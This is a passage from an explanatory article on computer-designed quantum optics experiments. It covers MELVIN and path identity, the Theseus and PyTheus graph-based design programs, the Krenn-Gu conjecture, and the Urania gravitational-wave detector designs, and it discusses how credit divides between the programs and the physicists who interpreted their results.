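The 2020 review has a similar problem. It states that its authors did not know the technique before MELVIN used it, but one of them, Zeilinger, had co-authored the 1994 experiment. In 2014 he and others had used induced coherence to take pictures of objects with light that never touched them. The statement may be true of Krenn, but only the connection with many-dimensional entanglement can have been new to Zeilinger.

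### Reducing the design to a principle

To find out which parts of the odd design mattered, the group ran MELVIN again, allowing several crystals with overlapping paths but no beam splitters or other means of mixing photons. It still found entangled states in many dimensions, using only crystals and parts that shift the twist. They then limited it to polarisation, with two values per photon and no trigger photon, and it found solutions again. According to the 2016 paper, this last, simpler result made the basic idea clear.

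One of the paper's examples is a four-photon GHZ state. Two crystals emit horizontally polarised pairs, one into paths *a* and *c* and the other into *b* and *d*. Two more emit vertically polarised pairs, one into *a* and *b* and the other into *c* and *d*. The experimenter keeps only the runs with one photon in each path. If the *ac* and *cd* crystals fire, there are two photons in *c* and none in *b*, so post-selection removes the run. The only combinations that fill all four paths are the two horizontal crystals together and the two vertical crystals together. With nothing to show which of these happened, the result is

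$$\frac{|HHHH\rangle + |VVVV\rangle}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The usual method uses a polarising beam splitter to combine pairs that are already entangled, but this layout needs neither the beam splitter nor the entangled pairs. It also tolerates some misalignment. A photon that strays from the shared path misses its detector, so its term loses weight in the state, but the experimenter can restore the balance by pumping the later crystals less.

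Four paths can be divided into pairs in exactly three ways: *ab* and *cd*, *ac* and *bd*, or *ad* and *bc*. Three rows of two crystals, one row for each division, with an extra twist added to every photon after each row, therefore give a three-dimensional GHZ state:

$$\frac{|0000\rangle + |1111\rangle + |2222\rangle}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

Explaining MELVIN's own layout for such a state took a term-by-term calculation, but here a reader can see where each term comes from by looking at the rows.

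The paper also proposes extending the pattern to six photons in five dimensions, but this extension is flawed. It uses five rows of three crystals: *ab–cd–ef*, *ac–be–df*, *ad–bf–ce*, *ae–bd–cf* and *af–bc–de*. The crystals *ab*, *ce* and *df*, which come from three different rows, also put one photon in each of the six paths. Post-selection would keep such events, adding an unwanted term to the state. Ten combinations have this problem. The flaw is hard to see in a drawing of crystals and beams but much easier to see in the graph description the group developed later. The two-photon scheme and the four-photon examples are unaffected.

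### Program or interpreters

Accounts of the discovery divide the credit differently, sometimes within one document. In *New computer inspired method of generating entanglement in the laboratory* (2017), the research institute IQOQI Vienna first credits its scientists with discovering the method, then describes it as "discovered by a computer algorithm", and then explains that the human part of the team identified the trick.

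The case for the program rests on how long people had missed the generalisation. The necessary crystals, plates and detectors had existed for about 20 years, and Zeilinger knew the older experiments first-hand. Aephraim Steinberg, a colleague of Krenn's in Toronto, told Scientific American that to his knowledge nobody had thought of the generalisation in the decades between, and that people "might never have done" so. Nora Tischler, then a doctoral student with Zeilinger, thought such an experiment clearly would not exist if an algorithm had not discovered it. Neither claim can be tested, but Hardy reached the two-photon version within months of the 1991 experiment without such a program, so the idea was at least not far beyond human reach.

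MELVIN produced one layout with an unusual vector. Under its criteria, (10,6,6) was one more acceptable answer, and the program included no expected limit of 9 that could have marked the result as surprising. Krenn did expect that limit, and he found out why the result exceeded it when he could have dismissed it as a bug. People connected the layout with the experiments of the 1990s, chose the restricted searches that isolated the trick, and worked out the GHZ schemes.

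They had also made the discovery possible beforehand by writing a simulator that included double emissions and setting a goal broad enough to allow an unusual result. A search for only the three-dimensional GHZ state would have rejected the (10,6,6) design.

It is fair to credit the program with discovering an example and people with discovering the concept. Path identity is a principle because people can use it to work out how to make a GHZ state, which they couldn't do from the (10,6,6) layout alone. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University took a similar view in Scientific American, saying that such algorithms were still far from "coming up with new concepts". *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), co-written by Krenn, distinguishes machines that help people understand something from machines that understand it themselves. MELVIN is the first kind, and it helped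 both by finding the layout and by running restricted searches that people used to interpret it.

In the 2016 paper, the inventors thanked "Melvin" for investigating 100 million experiments but did not list it as an author. In 2019, they playfully listed "Art I. Melvin" between Krenn and Zeilinger as a co-author of a short essay in *The sounds of science*. In the essay, they acknowledged that a human had so far always been needed to examine the solutions and decide whether they were surprising or taught anything new.

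### Experiments with shared paths

Kysela and colleagues built the first source of high-dimensional entanglement by path identity, with three crystals. They changed the scheme by sending the pump light and the photon pairs along separate paths between the crystals, so that they could adjust each term of the state independently, and by putting the spiral plate in the pump beam, where it could not disturb the pairs. A pump photon with four twists splits into two photons with two twists each, so the crystals emitted |0,0⟩, |2,2⟩ and |−2,−2⟩ along the same paths. By adjusting the phases, the researchers made three different maximally entangled states in three dimensions, with an average fidelity of 87.5 per cent. No state entangled in only two dimensions could exceed 66.7 per cent. With just two of the crystals, the average was 89.8 per cent, so adding the third dimension reduced the fidelity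 only slightly. But the crystals stood 60 centimetres apart and needed active stabilisation, which would make a much longer row difficult to run.

For three photons, the 2025 experiment at the end of the previous section used path identity and reached a clearly higher fidelity than MELVIN's GHZ layout had in 2017. But the two experiments encoded the values differently and were eight years apart, so the improvement can't be attributed to path identity alone.

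Other groups have used shared paths to extend the interference of 1994 from two photons to four. The arrangement resembles the four-crystal GHZ source, except that all the crystals emit identical photons. Two pairs of crystals can each fill the four detectors, and the resulting four-photon term is proportional to

$$\left(1 + e^{i\theta}\right)|a,b,c,d\rangle.$$

When θ = π, the detectors never all fire together, although each crystal still produces pairs. This is path identity without entanglement, because no property of the photons depends on where they came from.

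In *On-chip quantum interference between the origins of a multi-photon state* (2021), Feng, Zhang and colleagues report this effect on a silicon chip with four photon sources. The visibility (the difference between the highest and lowest count rates divided by their sum) reached 78.3 per cent, close to the 84 per cent they estimated their equipment could reach. The two-photon rates stayed almost constant, so the interference is between the two origins of the four-photon state. The rate at one pair of detectors did fluctuate by about 16 per cent, which they attribute to imperfect filtering.

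Scientific American reported that the chip had run for more than 16 hours, and that a larger tabletop version could not have stayed stable for so long. *Multiphoton non-local quantum interference controlled by an undetected photon* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2021) nevertheless describes a tabletop version, which measured about 0.8 by 1 metre and needed only 30 seconds for each data point. They found a visibility of 75.5 per cent. When they changed the phase of one photon and left it undetected, the joint count rate of the other three varied with a visibility of 29.8 per cent, compared with an ideal of 50 per cent. With a GHZ state, leaving one photon undetected would remove the interference altogether. The effect can't carry a signal faster than light, because the phase must always be set early enough for light to reach at least one of the other detections.

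A later experiment with four crystals has led to a dispute. In *Violation of Bell Inequality with Unentangled Photons* (2025), a team including Krenn, Zeilinger and Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported correlations stronger than local realism allows. According to standard theory, unentangled particles cannot produce such correlations. *Simple explanation of apparent Bell nonlocality of unentangled photons* (2025) accepts the data but argues that the apparent violation comes from misinterpreting them. One reason for caution is that four-photon interference appears only in runs where all four detectors fire, and the phase settings change how many such runs there are. *Unquestionable Bell theorem for interwoven frustrated down conversion processes* (2025) also examines extra assumptions in the team's inequality and works out a different test for the same type of apparatus.

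## Theseus and PyTheus: designs drawn as graphs that people can read

MELVIN describes an experiment as a list of parts in the order the light meets them. An experimenter can build from this list but can't easily see from it why the experiment works, as Krenn found with the design that led to path identity. In 2017 Krenn, Xuemei Gu and Zeilinger introduced another description, based on path identity, that represents an experiment as a drawing of dots and lines. In 2020 it became the basis of Theseus, a new search program that Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues presented in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* as a source of ideas as well as designs.

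### Experiments as graphs

Mathematicians call such a drawing a graph, the dots vertices and the lines edges. Here each vertex stands for the path of a photon to its detector. Each edge stands for a source that can emit a pair of photons, one into each of the two paths the edge connects. The colour of an edge gives the photons' mode, such as their polarisation or number of twists. If the two photons have different modes, the edge has a different colour at each end. Each edge also has a weight, a complex number that gives the amplitude for the source to emit its pair.

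If the experimenter keeps only the runs with one photon at every detector, the edges for the sources that fired must touch each vertex exactly once. Such a set of edges is called a perfect matching, and its amplitude is the product of its edge weights. If several perfect matchings give the photons the same values, their amplitudes add and may cancel.

Take four paths, with edges *ab* and *cd* in colour 0 and edges *ac* and *bd* in colour 1, all with the same weight. There are six ways to choose two of these edges. The choice *ab* and *cd* puts one photon with value 0 in every path, and *ac* and *bd* puts one photon with value 1 in every path. The other four choices leave a path empty, so post-selection removes them. The result is

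$$\frac{|0000\rangle + |1111\rangle}{\sqrt{2}},$$

the four-photon GHZ state. This is the four-crystal source from the previous section, with colours in place of polarisations. The flaw in the 2016 proposal for six photons in five dimensions is also easy to see in a graph, where it is a perfect matching with edges of three colours.

One graph can correspond to several kinds of apparatus, such as a row of crystals with overlapping paths, an arrangement of polarising beam splitters, or a chip with light-guiding channels. The person who translates the graph into components therefore still has design choices to make.

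### Searching by removing edges

Theseus starts with every edge that could exist. With *n* photons and *d* possible values there are *d*<sup>2</sup>*n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, which is 24 for four photons with two values and 135 for six photons with three. The program adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$L = (1-F) + \alpha\,|w|_1,$$

where *F* is the fidelity with the wanted state, |*w*|<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, and α is a positive number below 1. The second term penalises every weight, so edges that contribute little to the fidelity shrink towards zero. Because the loss varies smoothly with the weights, Theseus can use gradients, which MELVIN's pass-or-fail test did not allow. An edge with zero weight is the same as a missing source, so the program searches layouts by tuning numbers, much as the detector search described earlier did with its transparent mirrors.

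When the fidelity exceeds 0.95 and the weights are small enough, the program removes one edge and optimises the rest again. It can pick the edge at random, favour edges with small weights, or always pick the one with the smallest weight. If the smaller graph fails, the program tries again from new starting values, up to a set number of attempts. It stops when it cannot remove another edge.

A smaller graph is easier to interpret mainly because it has fewer perfect matchings. Six vertices can be paired off in 15 ways, and each edge has nine possible colourings because each end can take three values. The full graph therefore has 15 × 9<sup>3</sup> = 10,935 perfect matchings, which produce too many contributions and cancellations for a person to follow. The pruned graph for the six-photon state discussed below has nine edges and four perfect matchings, which fit in a small table.

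Krenn and his co-authors compared Theseus with earlier programs on two tasks. One was to find three-photon states with different Schmidt-rank vectors, the classes of entanglement that MELVIN had searched for. Theory allows 81 classes within the limits they set.

| Program | Classes found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| MELVIN | 51 | 150 hours |
| Theseus | 17 | 2 seconds |
| Theseus | 51 | under 15 minutes |
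| Theseus | 76 | 2 hours |

A program based on reinforcement learning had found 17 classes at about MELVIN's speed. Theseus found as many classes as MELVIN had, 600 times as fast, although part of that speedup comes from leaving the choice of optical components until after the search.

The other task was a gate in which one photon controls another, for photons with more than two values. An earlier search had needed 150,000 processor-hours, while Theseus found a simpler design in one processor-second, a speedup of more than 10<sup>8</sup>. The design is not exact, because some unwanted terms do not cancel and the experimenter has to suppress them by adjusting the weights. For the ordinary two-value gate, Theseus's solution uses the same idea as an experiment from 2004, so the graph gave physicists another way to read that experiment's design.

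### Six photons with three values

In 2020 no one knew how to make a three-dimensional GHZ state of six photons with pair sources and linear optics, and physicists had conjectured that it was impossible. Theseus found a design that comes as close to the state as the experimenter likes, but getting closer lowers the rate.

A graph that does this has the shape of a triangular prism. Its two triangles are *acd* and *bfe*, and the edges *ab*, *cf* and *de* connect them. The connecting edges have a small weight *w*, and the six edges of the triangles have weight 1. It has four perfect matchings:

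| Edges | Values in *a* to *f* | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| *cf*, *ad*, *be* | 000000 | *w* |
| *ab*, *cd*, *ef* | 111111 | *w* |
| *de*, *ac*, *bf* | 222222 | *w* |
| *ab*, *cf*, *de* | 110220 | *w*<sup>3</sup> |

Each wanted term uses one connecting edge. The unwanted term uses all three, so reducing *w* weakens it much faster than the others. The fidelity is the squared overlap with the ideal state, divided by the total:

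$$F = \frac{(w+w+w)^2}{3\,(3w^2+w^6)} = \frac{3}{3+w^4}.$$

At *w* = 1 the four terms are equally strong and the fidelity is 0.75. Lowering *w* to 0.5 raises the fidelity to about 0.98, but the rate of six-photon events, which is proportional to 3*w*<sup>2</sup> + *w*<sup>6</sup>, drops to about a fifth of its value at *w* = 1. At *w* = 0.3 the fidelity is 0.997, but the rate is only 7 per cent of its value at *w* = 1.

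This calculation leaves out runs in which the sources emit four pairs instead of three. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) includes them by giving the strong edges a weight *k* instead of 1. The wanted terms then have amplitude *k*<sup>2</sup>*w*, the unwanted term *w*<sup>3</sup>, and four-pair events roughly *k*<sup>4</sup>. For the wanted terms to dominate, *w* has to lie between *k*<sup>2</sup> and *k*. With *k* = 0.1, *w* must be between 0.01 and 0.1, preferably far from both ends. Beyond a certain point, an experimenter who wants a better state has to pump all the sources less, which lowers the rate much further.

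### Why the state cannot be perfect

If all the weights are positive, nothing can cancel, so a perfect GHZ state requires a graph in which every perfect matching has a single colour. In 2017 the mathematician Ilya Bogdanov answered a question Krenn had posted on MathOverflow by proving that such a graph can have three colours only if it has four vertices, and that larger graphs can have at most two.

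With six vertices, the edges of colours 0 and 1 must together form a single ring through all the vertices. If they formed two or more separate rings, one could choose colour 0 on one ring and colour 1 on another, which would give a mixed matching. Suppose the vertices are numbered from 1 to 6 around the ring. If an edge of colour 2 connects an odd vertex to an even one, it leaves an even number of vertices on each side, and edges of the ring can pair those off, which again gives a mixed matching. So colour 2 can connect only odd vertices to odd ones and even to even, but the three odd vertices cannot be divided into pairs.

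The Theseus paper treats graph arguments of this kind as ruling out a perfect six-photon state. That conclusion was not justified in 2020, because weights can also be negative or complex, and nobody had shown that the unwanted terms could not cancel. The general statement was a conjecture, known as the Krenn-Gu conjecture. It became well known among graph theorists, partly through cash rewards (Chandran and Gajjala, 2026, *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs*).

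Work with AI settled the conjecture in 2026. *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof found in April by AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for computer-checkable proofs. The proof shows that, for any even *N* of at least four, *N* photons from pair sources cannot form a perfect GHZ state with *N* or more dimensions. In September Rishi Rajasekaran used AI coding tools to prove the full conjecture, which covers the six-photon state with three values.

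The April proof can be interpreted physically as a thought experiment in which pair sources produce four photons in a perfect four-dimensional GHZ state. An experimenter measures the first photon in an equal superposition of its four values. Its partner from the same source is one of the other three photons. For each of these three, the experimenter can choose a measurement that makes the photon's amplitude cancel if it is the partner. If the experimenter measures all three this way, pair sources can never produce the chosen combination of results, whichever photon is the partner.

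A true GHZ state does sometimes produce this combination, if the three measurements have exactly one value in common. There are four values, and each of the three possible partners can exclude at most one of them from the measurements, so at least one remains. The measurements can then be chosen so that they share one remaining value and no other, which completes the contradiction. With only three values, the partners may exclude all of them, and the argument fails. It has to fail in that case, because a three-dimensional state of four photons exists.

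Krenn and colleagues could turn this proof into physics because its mathematics is simple. A computer has verified the September proof, but they know of nobody who has understood it yet.

Theseus's design is consistent with the theorem, which excludes a perfect state at a nonzero rate. In the prism, the unwanted term disappears completely only when *w* is zero, and then the wanted terms disappear too. A perfect state is possible with more resources. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues give an exact design for the six-photon state that uses two extra photons to make the unwanted matchings cancel. *Unbounded GHZ dimension from fixed-order multiphoton sources* (Li and Liu, 2026) proves that sources emitting three photons at a time can produce GHZ states with any number of dimensions, given enough paths. GPT generated all the proofs in that paper.

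### Foreseeing results without calculating them

Krenn and his co-authors claim that Theseus gave them scientific understanding, and they test that claim against a criterion from the philosopher Henk de Regt. In their paraphrase, scientists can understand a phenomenon if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. Their evidence is that they extended several of Theseus's designs to new cases without running the program again.

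The best example is a heralded pair of entangled photons. The photons leave in paths *a* and *b*, and detectors in other paths, called triggers, signal their presence. Theseus's design for photons with three values has six triggers, one for each value in *a* and one for each value in *b*. For each value, an edge of the matching colour connects *a* to its trigger, and another connects *b* to its trigger. Further edges connect the two triggers for each value.

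Suppose all six triggers fire and a photon with value 1 leaves in *a*. Its partner went to *a*'s trigger for value 1, so the matching trigger on *b*'s side can't have received its photon from the edge between the two triggers. That photon must have come from the source the trigger shares with *b*, so the photon in *b* also has value 1. This reasoning works for any number of values, and Krenn and colleagues used it to draw designs with up to five values.

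The triggers could also all fire with nothing in *a* or *b*, if each edge between triggers produced a pair. That takes only three pairs instead of four, so it would normally happen much more often than the wanted event. In Theseus's design, it can happen in two ways that have opposite signs, so they cancel. The physicists had not seen this trick before. When they ran Theseus again to find a heralded three-photon GHZ state, the new design removed a similar unwanted event in the same way.

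The heralded pair meets the criterion well, because a reader can predict what happens with four values from the drawing alone. But the reader still needs an exact calculation to decide whether the experiment is worth building. Ignoring all losses, the authors calculated 18.8 events per second at a fidelity of 2/3, but only 1.8 per hour at a fidelity of 0.9.

The authors' claim that the six-photon GHZ solution generalises immediately to more photons and more dimensions is only partly right. The solution does extend to more photons. The construction starts with the perfect four-photon graph, in which each of the three ways to pair off the vertices has its own colour. A triangle replaces one vertex, and each corner takes over one of the old vertex's three edges. Each side of the triangle takes the colour of the edge that leaves the opposite corner. The resulting graph is the prism.

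A triangle has three vertices, so a perfect matching must cross its boundary once or three times. The wanted matchings cross once and the unwanted one crosses three times, so weakening the crossing edges suppresses the unwanted matching more. Repeating the step adds two photons each time, again without optimisation.

Going beyond three dimensions is harder because four vertices can be paired off in only three ways. A fourth value has to reuse one of these pairings, say *ab* and *cd*. Then *ab* can fire with value 2 while *cd* fires with value 3, or the other way round. The product of the amplitudes of these two unwanted terms equals the product for the two wanted terms, because both products contain the same four weights. Reducing the weights therefore can't make both unwanted terms smaller than the wanted ones. The designs for this state that Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues later published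 use extra photons.

People can find this limit from the graph with a few lines of reasoning, which supports the claim that they can understand these designs, even though the authors' generalisation was too broad. Another weakness in the evidence is that the people who judged the designs easy to understand had invented the graph description and written the program. They did not test whether other physicists could make the same predictions.

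### A hundred designs

PyTheus is an open-source successor to Theseus, written in Python. Its graphs can also include single-photon sources, incoming photons and an environment to which information escapes, so the program can design measurements and communication schemes as well as states. The user writes a file that specifies the goal, the available sources and detectors, and any connections the design must not contain.

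Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues published a catalogue of 100 new designs, including designs for GHZ states in up to six dimensions, states for error correction in quantum computers, states that imitate magnetic materials, and quantum gates. One is for a mixed state that would violate a Bell inequality even though nobody can distil pure entanglement from it, which the physicist Asher Peres had conjectured was impossible. The team published the catalogue mainly to show how much the program can find, and they explain or generalise only some of the designs.

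In one such case, PyTheus had found graphs for two Dicke states, one with three photons and one with four. A Dicke state is a superposition of every way to distribute a fixed set of values among the photons. After plotting the graphs, the researchers noticed a pattern in how the extra photons connect to the rest. They then drew two more designs by hand and wrote rules for whole series of such states.

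Researchers also improved a PyTheus design while translating it into optical components. The design was for a puzzle called the Mean King's problem, in which Alice prepares a quantum state and a king measures it in one of several ways. Alice then makes a measurement of her own. After that, the king reveals which kind of measurement he chose, and she has to name his result. PyTheus's setup recognised one of the states Alice needs to identify. While converting the graph into an optical layout, the researchers found that adding detectors at the unused exits of the beam splitters would let the same setup recognise several others. With these detectors, Alice can always answer correctly in the version with two-value photons. In the three-value version, she can always answer correctly unless the king chooses one particular kind of measurement, in which case she may have to guess.

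### Entangling photons that never met

The best-known PyTheus design, number 76 in the catalogue, entangles two photons from independent sources. Physicists already had a method for this, entanglement swapping, which Zeilinger and others proposed in 1993. It starts with two entangled pairs, *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*. The experimenter brings *b* and *c* together at a beam splitter and makes a Bell-state measurement, which projects them onto a particular entangled state. This leaves *a* and *d* entangled, although they have never interacted.

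Sören Arlt, a student of Krenn's, asked PyTheus for a way to entangle *a* and *d* when detectors fire in *b* and *c*. The only special restriction was that no edge could connect *a* to *d*, because that would mean a common source. The program returned a design that neither starts with entangled pairs nor uses a Bell-state measurement. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine. His team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that the design would work, and recognised that it relied on multiphoton interference, the effect behind the four-crystal experiments in the previous section.

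The graph has the same four edges as the GHZ example: *ab*, *cd*, *ac* and *bd*. The difference is that the photons in *b* and *c* now always have the same value, say 0. When *ab* and *cd* fire, the photons in *a* and *d* both have value 0. When *ac* and *bd* fire, they both have value 1. The photons in *b* and *c* look the same either way, so nothing reveals which two sources fired, and the result is

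$$\frac{|0\rangle_a|0\rangle_d + |1\rangle_a|1\rangle_d}{\sqrt{2}}\;|0\rangle_b|0\rangle_c.$$

In entanglement swapping, the beam splitter and the joint detection erase the information about where the photons came from, whereas in this design path identity ensures that the information never exists. The goal given to PyTheus described the result and one forbidden connection but not the method, which left room for a design the experts did not expect.

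The graph also shows a limitation of the design. If *ab* and *ac* fire together, the detectors in *b* and *c* each receive a photon, but *a* has two photons and *d* has none. If *bd* and *cd* fire together, *d* has two and *a* has none. When all four sources are equally strong, these two cases make up half of the two-pair events with one photon each in *b* and *c*. Clicks in *b* and *c* therefore do not guarantee an entangled pair, so the experimenter also has to detect the photons in *a* and *d*.

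Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) built the design in Xiao-Song Ma's group at Nanjing University and reported it in *Entangling independent particles by path identity*. They used one crystal for all four sources. Two parallel laser beams passed through the crystal, then mirrors sent the beams back through it and aligned the photons from the first pass with the paths of those from the second. Wave plates rotated the polarisation of the outer photons from the first pass so that it differed from that of the outer photons from the second.

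When all four paths registered a detection, the state of *a* and *d* had a fidelity of 0.868 ± 0.007 with the intended entangled state. Without entanglement, the fidelity cannot exceed 0.5. The group also tested a Bell inequality, which limits a certain combination of correlations to 2 if local realism holds. They measured 2.27 ± 0.08, more than three standard deviations above the limit. The experiment showed that the design works in a laboratory, though it was not an independent check because Krenn is a co-author.

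The group then left the photon in *c* undetected, which standard entanglement swapping does not allow. Without that detector, they could no longer reject runs in which *ab* and *bd* both fired and put two photons in *b*. They made those two sources much weaker than the others, with an amplitude ratio of about 0.18, so that the two rarely fired together. The fidelity fell to 0.614 ± 0.011, still about ten standard deviations above 0.5. By the group's formula, the remaining unwanted term should lower the fidelity by only about 3 percentage points, so most of the loss must have had other causes.

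PyTheus also found a version for three entangled pairs, design 77. Alice and Bob each keep three photons from their own set of sources, and a third party, Charlie, detects four more, whereas three ordinary entanglement swaps would require detecting six. Charlie receives either three photons from Alice's side and one from Bob's, or one from Alice's and three from Bob's, and the design superposes the two possibilities.

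## Gravitational-wave detectors that their designers could not at first explain

A PyTheus graph is easy to read because a few edges produce each term of the result, but designs for gravitational-wave detectors had no such aid. When Krenn and Rana Adhikari, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), started searching for new designs, the first results were too cluttered for people to follow, despite Adhikari's experience leading the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s.

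### What limits LIGO

LIGO compares the laser light returning from two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. Operators adjust the arms so that the light almost cancels at the photodetector. A passing gravitational wave disturbs this cancellation by making one arm slightly longer than the other. The strain *h* is this difference in length divided by the length of an arm. A wave with *h* = 10<sup>−21</sup> changes the difference by 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> metres, a few thousandths of the diameter of a proton.

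Physicists have added several mirrors to this basic layout to strengthen the signal. According to *Generative Optical Design*, the web page of Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity group, a mirror at the entrance of each arm keeps the light inside for about 300 trips, which gives the arm an effective length of about 1,200 kilometres. Another mirror catches the light heading back to the laser and returns it to the interferometer. A third, at the output, changes which frequencies the detector responds to best.

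The light's long stay in the arms weakens the signal at high frequencies. Light needs about 4 milliseconds to cover 1,200 kilometres, but a wave at 1,000 hertz reverses direction every half millisecond, so much of its effect cancels before the light comes out. The shot noise, which comes from the random arrival of photons, stays the same. At low frequencies the mirrors move too much. Ubhi, Koponen and colleagues (2026) name ground motion, and noise in the sensors that measure it, as the limits below 20 hertz. Heat also makes the mirror coatings jitter, and the photons push the mirrors about as they bounce off, which is called radiation-pressure noise.

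Shot noise and radiation-pressure noise are both quantum effects, and reducing one increases the other. Leaving out the response of the arms, the combined noise power (the square of the strain noise) is

$$N = \frac{1}{L^2}\left(\frac{A}{P} + \frac{B\,P}{m^2\omega^4}\right),$$

where *L* is the arm length, *P* the light power in the arms, *m* the mass of a mirror, ω the frequency times 2π, and *A* and *B* are constants. More power lowers the first term, the shot noise, and raises the second. The best compromise is *P* = *m*ω<sup>2</sup>√(*A*/*B*), which gives

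$$N_{\min} = \frac{2\sqrt{AB}}{m\,\omega^2 L^2}.$$

This is the standard quantum limit, and √(*AB*) is proportional to Planck's constant. The best power grows with the square of the frequency, so no single power is best across the whole band. A detector tuned for 1,000 hertz would need 10,000 times the power of one tuned for 10 hertz.

The limit holds only if the two kinds of noise are independent. A layout that links them can go below it, so a new arrangement of mirrors might achieve more than better mirrors in the old arrangement. Squeezed light already helps, because it has less quantum noise in one property, such as phase, though more in another, such as amplitude. Since 2023 LIGO has sent this light through a 300-metre filter cavity, a pair of mirrors that makes the property with reduced noise depend on frequency. *Expanding the Quantum-Limited Gravitational-Wave Detection Horizon* (Wilkin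 and Richardson, 2025) proposes improving the existing layout further with optics that correct distortions precisely enough to allow more than a megawatt of circulating power and stronger squeezing.

### Four goals for one grid

Krenn and colleagues published their search for new layouts in *Physical Review X* in 2025. The numbers here come from the paper's December 2023 version. Their program, Urania, adjusts the grid of beam splitters and mirrors described in the first section. Some cells hold a one-way device for light instead of a beam splitter. Lasers or sources of squeezed light feed the grid from the left, top and bottom. A detector on the right mixes the outgoing light with a reference beam, so the experimenter can choose which combination of amplitude and phase to measure. A five-by-five grid has 463 settings.

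The simulator imitates a gravitational wave by lengthening all the horizontal paths while shortening all the vertical ones, then reversing the change, at the frequency of interest. It calculates how strongly the output responds. It also models the quantum fluctuations that enter through every open port and adds the lasers' frequency and intensity noise at the levels measured during LIGO's third observing run. It then divides the noise by the response to get the sensitivity.

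The physicists ran separate searches for four astronomical targets, changing only the frequency range. The objective in each search was an average of the logarithm of the sensitivity, plus penalties. A broadband detector, covering 20 to 5,000 hertz, would serve the same general purpose as LIGO. The range from 10 to 30 hertz should contain signals from mergers of black holes left by the first stars, which could help to measure how fast the universe expands. Signals from exploding stars should appear between 200 and 1,000 hertz. Between 800 and 3,000 hertz, physicists hope to detect what happens just after two neutron stars collide, when matter reaches densities that no laboratory can produce.

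The penalties limit light power because light passing through a mirror or beam splitter heats and distorts it. The paper gives the limit for this transmitted light as 2 kilowatts in its list of parameter ranges but as 5 kilowatts in its description of the penalty. The limit for reflected light is higher, at 3.5 megawatts, because most of that light never enters the glass.

During the search, the score stayed nearly flat for long periods and then jumped. Krenn and colleagues interpret the jumps as the moments when the program found a new strategy. The search took 1.5 million processor-hours, equivalent to running a thousand processors for about two months.

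### Gains over a tuned human design

The table shows the gains over Voyager, the planned successor to the current LIGO detectors, both in its original form and with its settings tuned for the same frequencies.

| Target | Range | Designs that beat tuned Voyager | Best gain over tuned Voyager | Best gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Early black holes | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
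| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| After neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 | 9.0 |

These add up to 59 designs, although the paper also gives the total as 50 in several places, and most news reports use 50.

The table gives maximum gains. Averaged over its range, the best supernova detector is only 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager, so most of its advantage lies in a narrow part of the band. The best detector for neutron-star collisions has an average gain of 4.1.

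A more sensitive detector can detect events proportionally farther away, and the volume of space within reach grows with the cube of the distance. A 4.1-fold gain in sensitivity therefore means about 69 times as many detectable neutron-star collisions, and a 1.6-fold gain means about four times as many supernovae. The supernova estimate is weak because astronomers expect to detect supernovae through gravitational waves only in or near our own galaxy, where stars are far from evenly spread.

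The comparison favours the new designs partly because it includes quantum and laser noise but leaves out noise from heat and ground motion, which matters most at low frequencies. The broadband design gains mainly at those frequencies, and according to the paper, using the full gain would require better mirror coatings. However, the accompanying public collection of designs, the Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo, includes some that beat Voyager even when noise from heat and ground motion is counted.

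Voyager is also the only human layout in the comparison. Theorists have proposed others that address the same weaknesses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), for example, designed a layout to detect signals from neutron stars after they collide. The figures show that Urania beat one well-developed plan after fair tuning, but not by how much it beat the best idea in the human literature.

### From clutter to three explained designs

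Quanta Magazine reports that the program could at first use thousands of parts and hundreds of kilometres of space. Adhikari said that the results "looked like alien things", without symmetry or beauty. He would have called such a design ridiculous, he said, if a student had brought it to him. The team needed months to understand what the program had found.

Much of the work was simplification. After the program had removed mirrors and lasers that made little difference, the physicists looked for parts of the grid that carried laser light but almost no signal. They replaced each of these parts with a single laser of the same brightness and phase. Some pairs of mirrors only delayed the light slightly, so one mirror in the right position could replace each pair. The physicists also shortened long cavities and made the mirrors more reflective to compensate. Then they optimised the remaining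 settings again.

Once the designs were small enough to draw, the physicists looked for parts with familiar functions, starting with the part that turns a gravitational wave into a change in the light. In most of the designs they examined, this part had an unusual layout. LIGO has one laser, whose light enters both arms through a beam splitter at the corner. In these designs, two lasers shine in from the far ends of the arms, and their light meets at the corner.

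If the two lasers are half a wave out of step, their light has opposite signs at the two exits of the corner beam splitter, while the signals from the two arms have the same sign. A mirror across one exit sends both back, so the laser light cancels and the signals add at the other exit. The broadband design needs two 36-watt lasers, compared with Voyager's single 152-watt laser. The operators would also have one fewer length to control, although keeping two separate lasers synchronized would be difficult. Krenn and colleagues suggest splitting the light from one laser instead and steering it to the arms with extra mirrors.

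This arrangement probably contributes little to the gain, although it is the most striking feature of the drawings. When the physicists replaced it with Voyager's in the simulated broadband detector, the response was the same. It also has human precedents in an old proposal by Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, and in the 2022 layout by Zhang and colleagues.

### The three-kilometre ring

The broadband design gets most of its advantage from how it handles the light after it leaves the arms. *Quanta* describes a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector. Its length and position match those of a filter cavity in the paper, which the light reaches through one-way devices. Adhikari's team concluded that the program was probably using ideas that Russian physicists developed decades earlier to reduce quantum noise.

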